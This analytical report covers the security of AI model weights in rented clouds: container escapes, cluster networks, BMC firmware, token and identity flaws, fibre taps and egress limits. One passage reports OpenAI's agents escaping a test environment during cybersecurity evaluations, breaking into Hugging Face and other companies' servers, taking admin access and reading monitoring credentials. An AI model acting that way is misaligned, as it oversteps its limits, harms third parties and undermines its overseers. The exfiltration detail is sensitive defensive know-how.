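Many AI services separate their customers with containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs but uses the server's operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own. Sharing the operating system lets containers start quickly and run with little overhead, but it also means a customer who breaks out of one may control everything on the server.

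A container needs software outside it to use an accelerator. On Nvidia hardware, this is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, part of which runs on the server with full privileges. The security firm Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit in 2024 that let a container take over its server, and another in 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the second a severity of 9.0 out of 10. A malicious customer could have used it to steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. Nvidia's advisory, which The Hacker News (2025) quotes, also lists data tampering as a possible result.

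Wiz demonstrated the 2025 flaw in May at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Nvidia published its fix in July. Wiz had already used similar container escapes on commercial services, reaching sensitive customer data at DigitalOcean and at Replicate, a company that runs AI models for its customers.

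These flaws threaten weights more directly than Rowhammer or leftover memory. An intruder who controls the server can copy a model at the speed of the network, and then has to get it out of the data centre. Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and advises providers to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. The KVM flaws of 2026 show that virtual machines fail too, but an attacker would have to break through the virtual machine as well as the container.

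A developer that leases a whole cluster has no other customers' containers on it, but many of its own teams and automated jobs share the cluster, and some of those jobs run code that models wrote. A container escape could turn access to a minor experiment into access to whatever else is on that server. The developer also needs to know whether it or the provider is responsible for installing the updates.

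### Networks too fast to inspect

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two kinds of connection inside an AI cluster. Links such as NVLink join the accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand join the racks. These networks are fast partly because one machine can read or write another's memory without involving the operating system at either end, but this also bypasses the point where security software would normally check the traffic.

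The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares this design with common data centre security standards, including NIST's catalogues and ISO 27001. The standards depend on operators being able to inspect traffic at certain points, and the think tank found that accelerator fabrics have no such points. An ordinary data centre puts its strongest defences at the boundary and divides the inside into segments, with checks between them. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between machines inside the boundary, and its volume makes the segments and checks less useful.

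According to the analysis, existing standards don't cover checkpoints in enough detail, and the Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. The analysis also finds that responding to an intrusion is harder because isolating part of a cluster wastes expensive computing time. An operator with only a vague alarm may be reluctant to stop a run that has been going for weeks.

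This is a study of documents, so it can't show how well any particular operator monitors its fabric. A company may have built its own controls, and the think tank says some have to improvise them. The study also considered only training sites with one owner and one tenant, the simplest case. But other evidence supports its findings. SecurityWeek, summarising an analysis by the security company Lava, describes these fabrics as "often unencrypted, poorly monitored, and highly privileged".

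Sharing adds to the problem. Jain and colleagues note that cloud providers run the switches and that several tenants' traffic may cross them. If the separation between tenants failed, one tenant's accelerator might be able to read another's memory. The software that enforces this separation has flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in Unified Fabric Manager, which Nvidia's customers use to run cluster networks. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026), from the same month, lists high-severity flaws in Nvidia's switch software, including one that could let an attacker run code. Nvidia has issued updates, and neither notice mentions an attack.

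Jain and colleagues propose software that scatters and shuffles a model's weights in memory to make a raw copy less useful. Only the serving program has the information needed to put the weights back in order. The software barely slowed the service in laboratory tests on Llama and Qwen models. The researchers say they aim to make theft harder, and the software would not stop an attacker who controls the server's operating system, hypervisor or firmware. Confidential computing instead uses hardware to restrict who can read the memory.

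Operators can still monitor the cluster's exits, which carry far less traffic than the fabric. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, warns that thieves could send the weights out through the management network instead of the main one. An operator that monitors only the main exits could miss the whole theft. A management port commonly runs at 1 gigabit per second, which is fast enough to send out the 2-terabyte model in about four and a half hours.

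### Controllers beneath the operating system

The management network connects to a baseboard management controller (BMC) in each server, a small computer with its own processor and software. The BMC works even when the server is off, and staff use it to restart the server, reinstall its operating system or update its firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, points out that a BMC has more privileges than the server it manages, with continual access to the server's files and memory. Security software on the server may not detect an intruder in the BMC.

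In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, software for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The flaw let attackers bypass the login remotely and had the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* names HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as makers of affected products. AMI had released patches in March, so the servers still at risk were those whose operators hadn't installed them. CISA named no victims, and no public evidence connects the attacks to an AI cluster.

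In August 2026, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* reported more vulnerabilities in controllers from Supermicro, HPE, Dell and others, and in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative. According to TechSpot, runZero's founder, HD Moore, told the Black Hat conference that many of the weaknesses he found in the same technology in 2013 are still there, and he presented more than a dozen new ones.

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) should not be reachable from the internet. In July, Lava's researchers found 36,872 exposed server management interfaces, some of them on equipment for AI data centres (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). The count doesn't show how well the largest clouds protect their BMCs, and it is more worrying for developers that rent from smaller providers.

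The Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to treat the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category, because an intruder there can spread across a whole cluster. Operators should isolate the network, restrict and monitor access to the BMCs, and vet the companies that supply firmware. In most rented arrangements only the provider can take these steps, and the developer may have no way to check that it has.

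### What a dedicated server inherits

RAND's SL3 requires a dedicated server for the weights, which removes other tenants who could exploit data left in memory, flipped bits or a weak container. But providers rent the same server to one customer after another, and a previous customer may have left something malicious in it.

In February 2019, Eclypsium published a test of whether firmware changes on a rented server in IBM's commercial cloud would survive its return. Its researchers rented a server, made a harmless one-bit change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller (BMC), added an administrator account and returned the machine. They later rented the same server through a different customer account. IBM had deleted the extra administrator account, but the altered firmware was still there. The BMC also had the same root password as before, and its logs still contained the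 previous customer's activity. The researchers had chosen a data centre with few servers of that type, which made it easier to get the same one again. An attacker trying to reach a particular customer would probably find this harder.

IBM called the problem low severity, while Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it benefits from a high rating, but IBM's rating seems too low given how much of the server a BMC controls. IBM responded by overwriting the controllers' firmware with a clean copy. Tech Monitor reports that Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access on the morning of 26 February, after IBM had reportedly done this.

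The test is more than seven years old and covered one provider. A cluster that one developer leases for years also changes hands much less often than a server that anyone can rent by the hour. But eventually it does, and the next user may be a competitor. When Anthropic leaves SpaceX's clusters, for example, the machines go back to a rival developer. Anthropic can encrypt its disks from the start and destroy the keys when it leaves, but it can't easily check what remains in the controllers, because SpaceX administers them.

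Even a new server runs firmware that the provider or manufacturer chose and can replace. Attestation can help, because it lets the tenant compare the firmware the hardware reports with an approved version. The check covers only the components included in the attestation report, so a tenant relying on it needs to know whether the baseboard management controller (BMC) is one of them.

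## Failures in cloud software and identity systems

A developer that rents whole servers doesn't share processors with the provider's other customers, but it still shares the provider's control plane with them. When one of its engineers tries to start a job or download a checkpoint, the provider's software determines whether to allow it.

An identity system first checks who is making the request and issues a token, a short digital pass that names the user and the user's tenant. The identity system signs the token with a secret signing key. The engineer's computer attaches the token to each request. The storage or computing service that receives the request checks the signature, reads the name and looks up what that user may do. It normally doesn't contact the identity system, because only that system should be able to produce a valid signature.

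Software gets tokens too. Much of a cloud consists of the provider's own services calling one another, for example when a training service fetches a customer's data from storage. These services have their own identities, and some act for thousands of customers.

The only barrier between two tenants' files may therefore be a name in a token and an entry in a list of permissions. Since all tenants depend on the same code, a mistake in it can expose many of them at once. The storage service sends files to an attacker who passes the permission check as quickly as it would to their owner, so the illustrative 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit link. Encrypting the stored files may not help, because the service that holds the decryption keys often relies on the same identity system.

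### Private models within reach

Hugging Face runs the best-known public library of AI models and also stores and runs private models for customers. In April 2024, Wiz published a test of whether one customer could reach another's models. Pickle files, a common format for models, can contain code that runs when a server loads the model. Hugging Face scanned uploads and flagged the dangerous ones but would still run them.

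Wiz uploaded a private model containing its own code to Hugging Face, which ran it on a cluster shared with other customers. The model's container should have confined the code, but the cluster let programs in the container take on the identity of the server they ran on. Wiz used that identity to obtain credentials that could have given it access to other customers' models. Wiz calls this a common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in the Amazon service that Hugging Face used to manage its containers.

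Wiz also tested Spaces, the Hugging Face service where customers host AI applications. Hugging Face kept many customers' packaged applications in one internal store and didn't properly limit access to it, so one customer could have overwritten another's application with an altered version. This could have harmed anyone who used the application.

Neither company reported that anyone had taken a customer's model. Wiz showed Hugging Face its findings before publishing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Hugging Face said it had fixed all the issues and had more strictly separated the areas where models run. It still accepts pickle files because many researchers use them, though it promotes a safer format and has not ruled out dropping pickle later. The company therefore still runs code from strangers and relies on its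 containment, which is hard to avoid for a business that runs whatever models its customers upload.

Wiz found a different weakness at Replicate, a smaller host, and could exploit it without breaking out of its container. The container shared a network with one of Replicate's own programs, and the traffic was unencrypted, which gave Wiz a way into a queue holding many customers' requests. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, an attacker could have read and altered other customers' prompts and answers and sent questions to their private models. This is less serious than copying the weights, although someone who can question a model freely can train an imitation on its answers.

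Wiz set out to demonstrate the flaw on a request from a second account of its own, and says no customer data was compromised. The Hacker News (2024) reports no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Replicate had a full fix in place within 24 hours, according to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, which summarizes the company's own post. Replicate encrypted all its internal traffic and removed some network privileges from customers' containers. TechTarget reports that Wiz later found similar problems in SAP AI Core, so they weren't confined to young companies.

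Google's Vertex AI lets customers tune language models on their own data. Tuning produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the underlying model behaves. For Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak*, researchers deployed a malicious model on the service. It ran under an identity with read-only access to every other model deployed in the same project, which is a customer's workspace on Google's cloud. That was enough for the researchers to copy the adapters directly from storage, even though Google's console blocked customers from exporting tuned language models. They also found that anyone with permission to create a custom training job could gain access to all of the project's stored data.

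The researchers did this in their own test project, so they did not show that one Google customer could steal another's models. An adapter also doesn't contain the underlying model. Google has fixed both flaws. The finding matters to a frontier developer mainly as a warning about its own projects. If the developer had kept a minor experiment and its best model in the same project, a single malicious download could have exposed both.

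Microsoft fixed flaws in its AI service, Azure Machine Learning, after Wiz and another security firm, Tenable, reported them. An attacker could use the flaws to make Microsoft's servers send requests, which other internal systems may trust because they come from inside. Microsoft blocked this on 9 May 2024 by checking customers' input more strictly, according to its *Mitigating SSRF vulnerabilities impacting Azure Machine Learning* (2024). The company also began to review the traffic between its services.

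These cases are most relevant to managed model services, although none involved a frontier developer's flagship model. In them, companies of very different sizes made the same mistake of giving a component that ran customers' code more authority than it needed.

### Intrusions at Hugging Face

Hugging Face has also dealt with real intruders. SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that in mid-2024 the company detected unauthorised access to Spaces that may have exposed some customers' "secrets", the stored passwords and keys that let their applications use other services. Stolen secrets could have given the intruders access to accounts outside Hugging Face. The company revoked the exposed tokens it had issued and introduced a key management service for the secrets. It also planned to replace its broad access tokens with ones that open only specified resources, according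 to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*.

A more serious intrusion followed in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code when the company's servers processed it. The AI system gained control of the server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Wiz had also used customer uploads to run code on a shared system in 2024, though its files were models rather than data.

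Hugging Face closed the route, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It found no tampering with public models and confirmed that its published software was clean. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

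The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test environment while trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, another cloud company, and a user's account on a service that OpenAI did not name.

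OpenAI's own systems failed in the same way. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, models exploited a recently published Linux flaw to take over a machine underneath their test environment. They eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Across the internal breach, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In a separate test the same day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator credential.

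Sabin doesn't list model weights among the things the agents reached, and the agents had administrator access to only part of the infrastructure. The incident is still the closest public case to the weight theft that worries developers, because the agents gained that access inside a frontier developer's own cloud. OpenAI had a chance to stop them when a monitoring tool raised an alert about them on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

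### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used forged tokens to break into the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of government and industry experts, counts 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

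The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for its consumer services. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced its consumer keys by hand, and after this caused a major outage in 2021, it stopped replacing them altogether. The key should also have been useless against business customers, but an error in the software that checked tokens caused Microsoft's business email service to accept it. The group could then open essentially any mailbox on the service.

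Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion when the State Department's security staff spotted unusual access to the department's mail systems on 15 June. The next day, a detection rule that the department had written itself set off several alerts. The rule used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The group had already been reading some mailboxes for weeks. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruder had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, and did not realise until 26 June that someone was forging tokens. Between 24 June and 3 July it cancelled the key, corrected the check, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring.

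Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to find out what had happened. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered the unexplained theft worse than one by known means, because Microsoft couldn't tell whether it had fixed the weakness the group used. Microsoft also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys.

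The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It found that other large cloud providers had controls that would have blocked or detected the attack, so the case is better evidence about Microsoft in 2023 than about clouds in general. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. Microsoft later said that the group had also reached some source code and internal systems.

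In the known cases, the intruders used the stolen key to take email, and no public evidence connects the theft to an AI model. But storage and computing services also use signed tokens, and the Board cites a finding by Wiz that the key could sign tokens for many more types of application than Microsoft had first reported. The group is also a plausible threat to AI developers. Investigators link it to intrusions at Google in 2009 and at the security company RSA in 2011, and the Google intruders had looked for where companies keep their login keys. A group that patient fits RAND's OC4 category, which covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored hackers.

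### Tokens and keys that opened other tenants

In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, that might have let an attacker do more damage without stealing a key. Microsoft's services used undocumented internal passes called Actor tokens to act on behalf of users. An old interface did not check these tokens properly and accepted one tenant's tokens in another. According to The Stack, Mollema could use a token from his own test tenant to log in as any user of any other tenant, including its top administrators.

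An attacker with that access could have created accounts and given them any permission. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explains that the attacker could also have used these accounts to access the victim's resources on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek notes that some national clouds may have been out of reach, but few published flaws have exposed so many organisations at once. A developer could have been at risk without renting Microsoft's servers, because many companies use Entra ID for employee logins to other services.

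Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide within three days of Mollema's report and added further protections in August. It says it found no evidence of abuse. Mollema didn't break into other organisations to demonstrate the flaw, so it remains a researcher's finding rather than a documented attack.

In 2021, Wiz found ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Cosmos DB service that exposed long-lived keys. Cosmos DB stores customers' databases, each with a primary key, and a fault in a built-in tool for displaying data could give one customer another's key. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021), these keys gave complete and unrestricted remote access. Microsoft learned of the flaw on 12 August and repaired it by 14 August, a date the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also gives.

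That repair didn't cancel any keys that someone might already have copied, so those keys would work until customers changed them. Microsoft could not change the keys itself, SiliconANGLE (2021) reports, so it emailed customers and asked them to do it. It contacted about 3,300 customers, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'*, and said its investigation indicated that nobody had used the flaw to access customer data. Wiz's *ChaosDB* says Microsoft notified over 30% of Cosmos DB's customers and argues that more were affected.

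### Fast repairs and missing logs

An advantage of the cloud is that the provider can fix a flaw for all customers at once. Replicate fixed its flaw in a day, and Microsoft fixed those in Cosmos DB and Entra ID in two or three days, without customers having to install anything. By contrast, attackers in 2025 were still exploiting a flaw in server management controllers three months after a patch was released, because each operator had to install it. A developer that runs its own identity system would have to find and fix its own mistakes, probably with fewer security engineers than Microsoft or Google.

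But repair times are counted from the day the provider learns of the flaw. If an attacker finds it first, the provider may not learn of it for months, and copying a model takes minutes or hours. Losing model weights this way is especially bad because the developer can't simply replace them, as a customer would replace a leaked password. It would have to train a new model, and the thief would still have the old one.

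Providers usually say they found no sign that an attacker used a flaw, and they are often the only ones in a position to look. Mollema could have read other tenants' data through Entra ID without leaving a record in those tenants' own logs. Trend Micro's *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service* describes an information leak on machines that Microsoft manages for its customers, which an attacker could also have used without appearing in the cloud's standard logs. Even the provider's own records may not go back far enough. Microsoft kept the logs that covered the email intrusion for 30 days as standard, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the break-in may have started before the earliest date Microsoft published.

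I give the providers' statements some weight because Microsoft and the others have large internal records and a strong reason to look for abuse. But they also have a reason to describe the results favourably, and in the crash-dump case a provider let a mistaken explanation stand. A statement of "no evidence of abuse" is much more informative when the provider says which logs it searched and how far back they go. The short public statements about Entra ID and Cosmos DB omit these details.

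Customers may never hear of some flaws. Software makers conventionally give each vulnerability a public number, but the Board found that cloud providers don't always do this when customers have nothing to install. That makes it hard to count cloud failures or compare providers. Microsoft has since become more open about such flaws, and it published a numbered notice for the Entra ID flaw even though customers didn't need to act. The notice was brief, and SecurityWeek complains that it hid how serious the danger had been.

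A tenant can improve its security by paying for the fullest logs, keeping copies outside the provider's systems, and writing its own alerts, as the State Department did. It can also keep its most valuable weights in a separate account that few people or programs may use. These steps are effective against stolen passwords and excessive permissions, but much less so against a forged administrator token, which the provider's software treats as genuine.

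### Compared with side channels

The processor leaks that university groups have demonstrated are a slower and narrower threat than control-plane failures.

| | Side channels on shared processors | Cloud software and identity flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 to 32 bytes per second in recent attacks on virtual machines | Up to network speed |
| Reach | Data on the same server | From one project, as in Vertex AI, to nearly every tenant, as in Entra ID |
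| Effect of renting whole servers | Removes the hostile neighbour | Little or none |
| Repair | Workarounds until the operator retires the chip | Often days, once the provider knows |
| Use outside research | No public case | Storm-0558's email theft; the intrusions at Hugging Face |

The last row needs some caution because side channels leave few traces, so real attacks might have gone undetected. But the Entra ID flaw would also have left few traces, and investigators have still caught real intruders using stolen keys and credentials. The difference in known cases probably reflects what attackers do, since forging a token or using a stolen credential gives them more for less work than timing a cache.

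However, software flaws are less dependable for an attacker than hardware flaws. A provider can fix a software flaw overnight without knowing that anyone was using it, whereas a flaw in a chip can last as long as the chip. A state planning an operation years ahead might value a lasting flaw, even one that leaks only a few bytes per second.

Attackers could also use the slow leaks to get the keys that the fast attacks need, because a signing key is small enough to leak in minutes. Providers try to prevent this by keeping signing keys on systems isolated from the machines that run customers' code. Storm-0558 got a Microsoft signing key even though Microsoft had such a system.

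## Cross-connects and links between data centres

An intruder who has reached a model's weights still has to get them out of the data centre. The developer also sends weights out whenever it copies a model to another site. Both transfers depend on cables and routers that mostly belong to other companies.

### From the rack to the next site

In a colocation building, traffic leaves a tenant's equipment through a cross-connect. Equinix (2026), one of the largest colocation operators, lets customers lay their own cables inside a private cage but has its own staff install every cross-connect. Some run straight to another tenant's equipment, and others run to the meet-me room, a shared room where telecoms carriers connect their networks to one another and to the building's tenants.

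Operators guard this room closely. STACK Infrastructure's *Meet Me Room Policy, Rules, and Regulations* (2025) requires a carrier or client to approve each visitor in advance, and STACK's staff escort them. Visitors need a badge and a biometric check, and STACK keeps camera recordings for 93 days. Tenants don't normally touch their own connection points in the room. STACK makes the connections for them, and only after it has a letter of authority from the company that provides the port at the other end.

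These rules make it hard for a stranger to attach something to a tenant's cable, but to know what is attached, the tenant has to rely on the operator's records, which may have gaps. Equinix scheduled a seven-month audit of three data centres in Manila to check that it had identified and labelled all the equipment and cabling. It warned customers that any cabling it couldn't audit would not appear in their online accounts.

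A label that helps a technician find the right cable would also help a spy find it. STACK requires each cable label to give the room, rack, panel and port at both ends, which prevents mistakes. *Meet-me room risks for owners*, guidance from Britain's protective security agency, NPSA, asks operators whether their racks are anonymous enough to stop an intruder from working out where data go.

A carrier takes the traffic from the meet-me room to the next site through its fibre and routers. The carrier's staff can access those routers, and so can anyone who breaks into them. A developer that rents from a large cloud usually sees none of this, because the provider arranges the links between its own sites.

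### What encryption covers

Cloud providers sell private lines that join a customer's equipment to the provider's network. A developer with some machines in a colocation cage might use one to move weights. These lines avoid the public internet, but AWS does not encrypt traffic on its version, Direct Connect, by default. Customers with a dedicated line can often turn on MACsec at no extra charge. This standard encrypts everything passing between two neighbouring routers.

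According to AWS's *MAC Security in Direct Connect*, a new MACsec line starts in a default mode that falls back to unencrypted traffic if the routers can't agree on encryption. Customers can instead choose a strict mode that stops all traffic in that case. But if a strict line loses its last key, AWS switches it back to the default mode to avoid an interruption, so a developer that sends weights this way needs to keep checking the setting.

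MACsec also protects only part of the route. When a customer connects to Google through a partner carrier, MACsec encrypts traffic only between Google's router and the carrier's, according to Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview*. The customer has to arrange protection across the rest of the carrier's network. The largest clouds encrypt more by default within their own networks. AWS encrypts all data between its Direct Connect locations and its regions, and Google encrypts customer data within and between its data centres. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* lists some exceptions, including the very fast links that join accelerators inside a cluster.

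Each router on a MACsec route decrypts the traffic and, at best, encrypts it again for the next link. MACsec therefore protects against someone who taps the cable but not against someone who controls a router. End-to-end encryption protects against both, because the sending program encrypts the weights and only the receiving program can decrypt them. A developer can set this up without help from the carrier or the cloud provider.

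Someone watching a perfectly encrypted link can still see how much data passes and when, and often which networks or machines are communicating. If a training site sends 2 terabytes to each of a dozen other sites, the developer is probably about to release a model. Regular bursts might show how often a training run copies its checkpoints elsewhere, and a sudden stop might mean the run has failed. When a model streams its answers a few words at a time, the size and timing of the packets can hint at the subject. None of this reveals the weights, but it could help a spy choose which building to target and when. A developer can hide the pattern by sending dummy data to keep the traffic constant, but this wastes capacity.

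### The taps on Google and Yahoo

Intelligence agencies have tapped private links between data centres before. *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a Washington Post story reprinted in the Tico Times, draws on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents describe MUSCULAR, a joint project in which the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied entire data flows from the fibre linking Yahoo's and Google's respective data centres. According to one document, the project yielded 181,280,466 new records in 30 days. GCHQ held the traffic in a buffer for three to five days while NSA software decoded the companies' internal formats and selected the data the NSA wanted.

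Google protected its buildings with guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks. Google and Yahoo had also bought or leased fibre for their exclusive use, and insiders said the companies had reason to think these private networks were safe. But the traffic between sites was unencrypted. Yahoo sometimes sent whole email archives from one data centre to another, so a tap could collect years of stored messages at once. An AI developer that copied a model over an unencrypted link would be exposed in the same way. Monitoring outgoing traffic wouldn't reveal a passive tap, because the tap sends nothing out of the data centre.

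The documents are strong evidence that the agencies collected this data, but they don't show how. US officials declined to confirm or deny the operation. Google said it was not aware of it, and Yahoo said it had given no government agency access to its data centres. *NSA may have tapped data on cables* reports that people who knew the companies' systems believed the agencies had tapped fibre belonging to carriers. Suspicion fell on Level 3, whose cables both companies used. Level 3 said it gave governments access to customer data only when the law compelled it. The reporters could not establish where the taps were.

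Google was already rushing to encrypt these links when the Post approached it. Yahoo had announced no such plan, but The Next Web (2014) reported that it finished encrypting its own by 31 March 2014, five months after the story. Google (2017) said that it automatically encrypts traffic that leaves the physical boundaries it controls. A tap on the largest clouds' fibre would therefore probably collect only unreadable data today. Developers that rent from smaller providers would need to ask whether those providers also encrypt their links.

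### Salt Typhoon

An attacker who breaks into a carrier's routers can watch traffic without physically tapping a cable. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, did this. It compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to gather phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

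The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by several agencies, reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers focus on the large routers at the core and edge of telecoms networks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PRC cyber actors target telecommunications companies* reports that in February 2025 intruders got into three network devices at a Canadian carrier and changed the settings of at least one. The agency is sure the break-in happened and says Salt Typhoon was probably responsible.

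TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) summarises T-Mobile's published account of the attack. The hackers came in through another carrier's connection, posing as a trusted router at the edge of T-Mobile's network. The company says they got no further than its network devices and did not reach customers' calls or messages, but it gives too little detail for outsiders to check this. SC Media reports that T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues cut the compromised system's cable at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington.

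The evidence that the group also reached a colocation operator is much weaker. Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025) reported that CISA believed the hackers might have compromised Digital Realty. Digital Realty has more than 300 data centres and lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia among its clients. The claim came from one anonymous person, CISA would not discuss it, and Digital Realty did not respond. Two other people said the NSA had judged that Comcast was likely affected, but the agencies' lists of victims didn't always match.

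Such claims are easily exaggerated. The security company Recorded Future found compromised devices at internet addresses owned by Comcast and six other companies, according to Claims Journal (2025), but it did not say that the hackers had breached the companies themselves. The devices probably belonged to the companies' customers.

A state-backed group may therefore have got into one of the world's largest colocation companies, but this is unconfirmed. If it did, the danger to tenants depends on what it reached, since control of a router matters far more than a stolen visitor list. Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global, told Defense One that intruders might be able to watch traffic between colocation sites and clouds, including storage transfers. This traffic would include any model being moved from a tenant's cage to a cloud. Hanselman thought companies might protect such traffic less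 because it doesn't cross the open internet.

Clearer answers may be slow to come. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the theft of Microsoft's signing key, was still studying Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed the board. One of Defense One's sources said outside lawyers at two major US carriers had told staff not to look for signs of the group. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner said he believed the hackers were still inside US carriers, though he was still getting conflicting assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025).

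Marc Rogers, a telecoms security specialist, told Defense One that the group got in mostly through old flaws and stolen credentials. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government received a warning in 2022 that weaknesses in the country's telecoms networks were "perilous".

Some carriers that worry the US government openly rent data-centre space. A bipartisan House report in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States despite federal crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the House report as linking these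 footholds to the Salt Typhoon hack. A route through a carrier's network doesn't prove that the carrier took part, but a developer choosing a colocation building has good reason to ask who else connects there, and to assume that a hostile state can read whatever its carriers can read.

### More links for the same weights

To serve a model worldwide, a developer has to send the finished model to many places. Anthropic serves Claude both directly and through the three large clouds, so each new version has to reach several companies' networks and then the sites within them. A developer with 50 inference sites that released a new model every month would make 600 such transfers a year.

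A developer needs additional links between sites when it splits one training run across them, for example because no single site has enough power. The sites must keep their copies of the model synchronised. In the simplest method, each site calculates a correction to every weight, and the sites then exchange and combine their corrections. For an illustrative model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, each site would send 2 terabytes per exchange. One exchange a minute would require a sustained rate of about 270 gigabits per second. Developers can reduce the bandwidth needed by exchanging corrections less often.

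Someone who had stolen one checkpoint could in principle use the corrections to keep the copy up to date, even though the corrections are not the weights themselves. Someone who could change the corrections in transit might damage the model. MACsec and Google's internal encryption both encrypt the data and detect such changes.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Link encryption does not protect weights that an intruder can already read on the server. The main remaining defence at the boundary is an egress limit. It slows every large transfer, including theft of the weights, which gives the defender time to notice. It does little to protect a secret algorithm because, as IAPS points out, a person can memorise one.

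Anthropic limits egress as part of a programme aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Its risk report describes network-level restrictions that slow data leaving sensitive environments, but gives no rate. Two other controls cover gaps that these limits could leave. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Without it, a thief might bypass the limits by copying the files to another account in the same cloud. The other rejects requests for sensitive resources from unapproved networks, so a stolen token won't work on the attacker's own machines.

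The cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each user receives an average of ten pages of text a day. Ten pages take about 30,000 bytes, so a service with 100 million daily users would send out 3 terabytes a day, more than the illustrative 2-terabyte model. Spread over 50 sites, that is 60 gigabytes a day from each. If the cap at one site allowed 10% more than this for busy periods, a thief using only that spare capacity would need 333 days to send the model.

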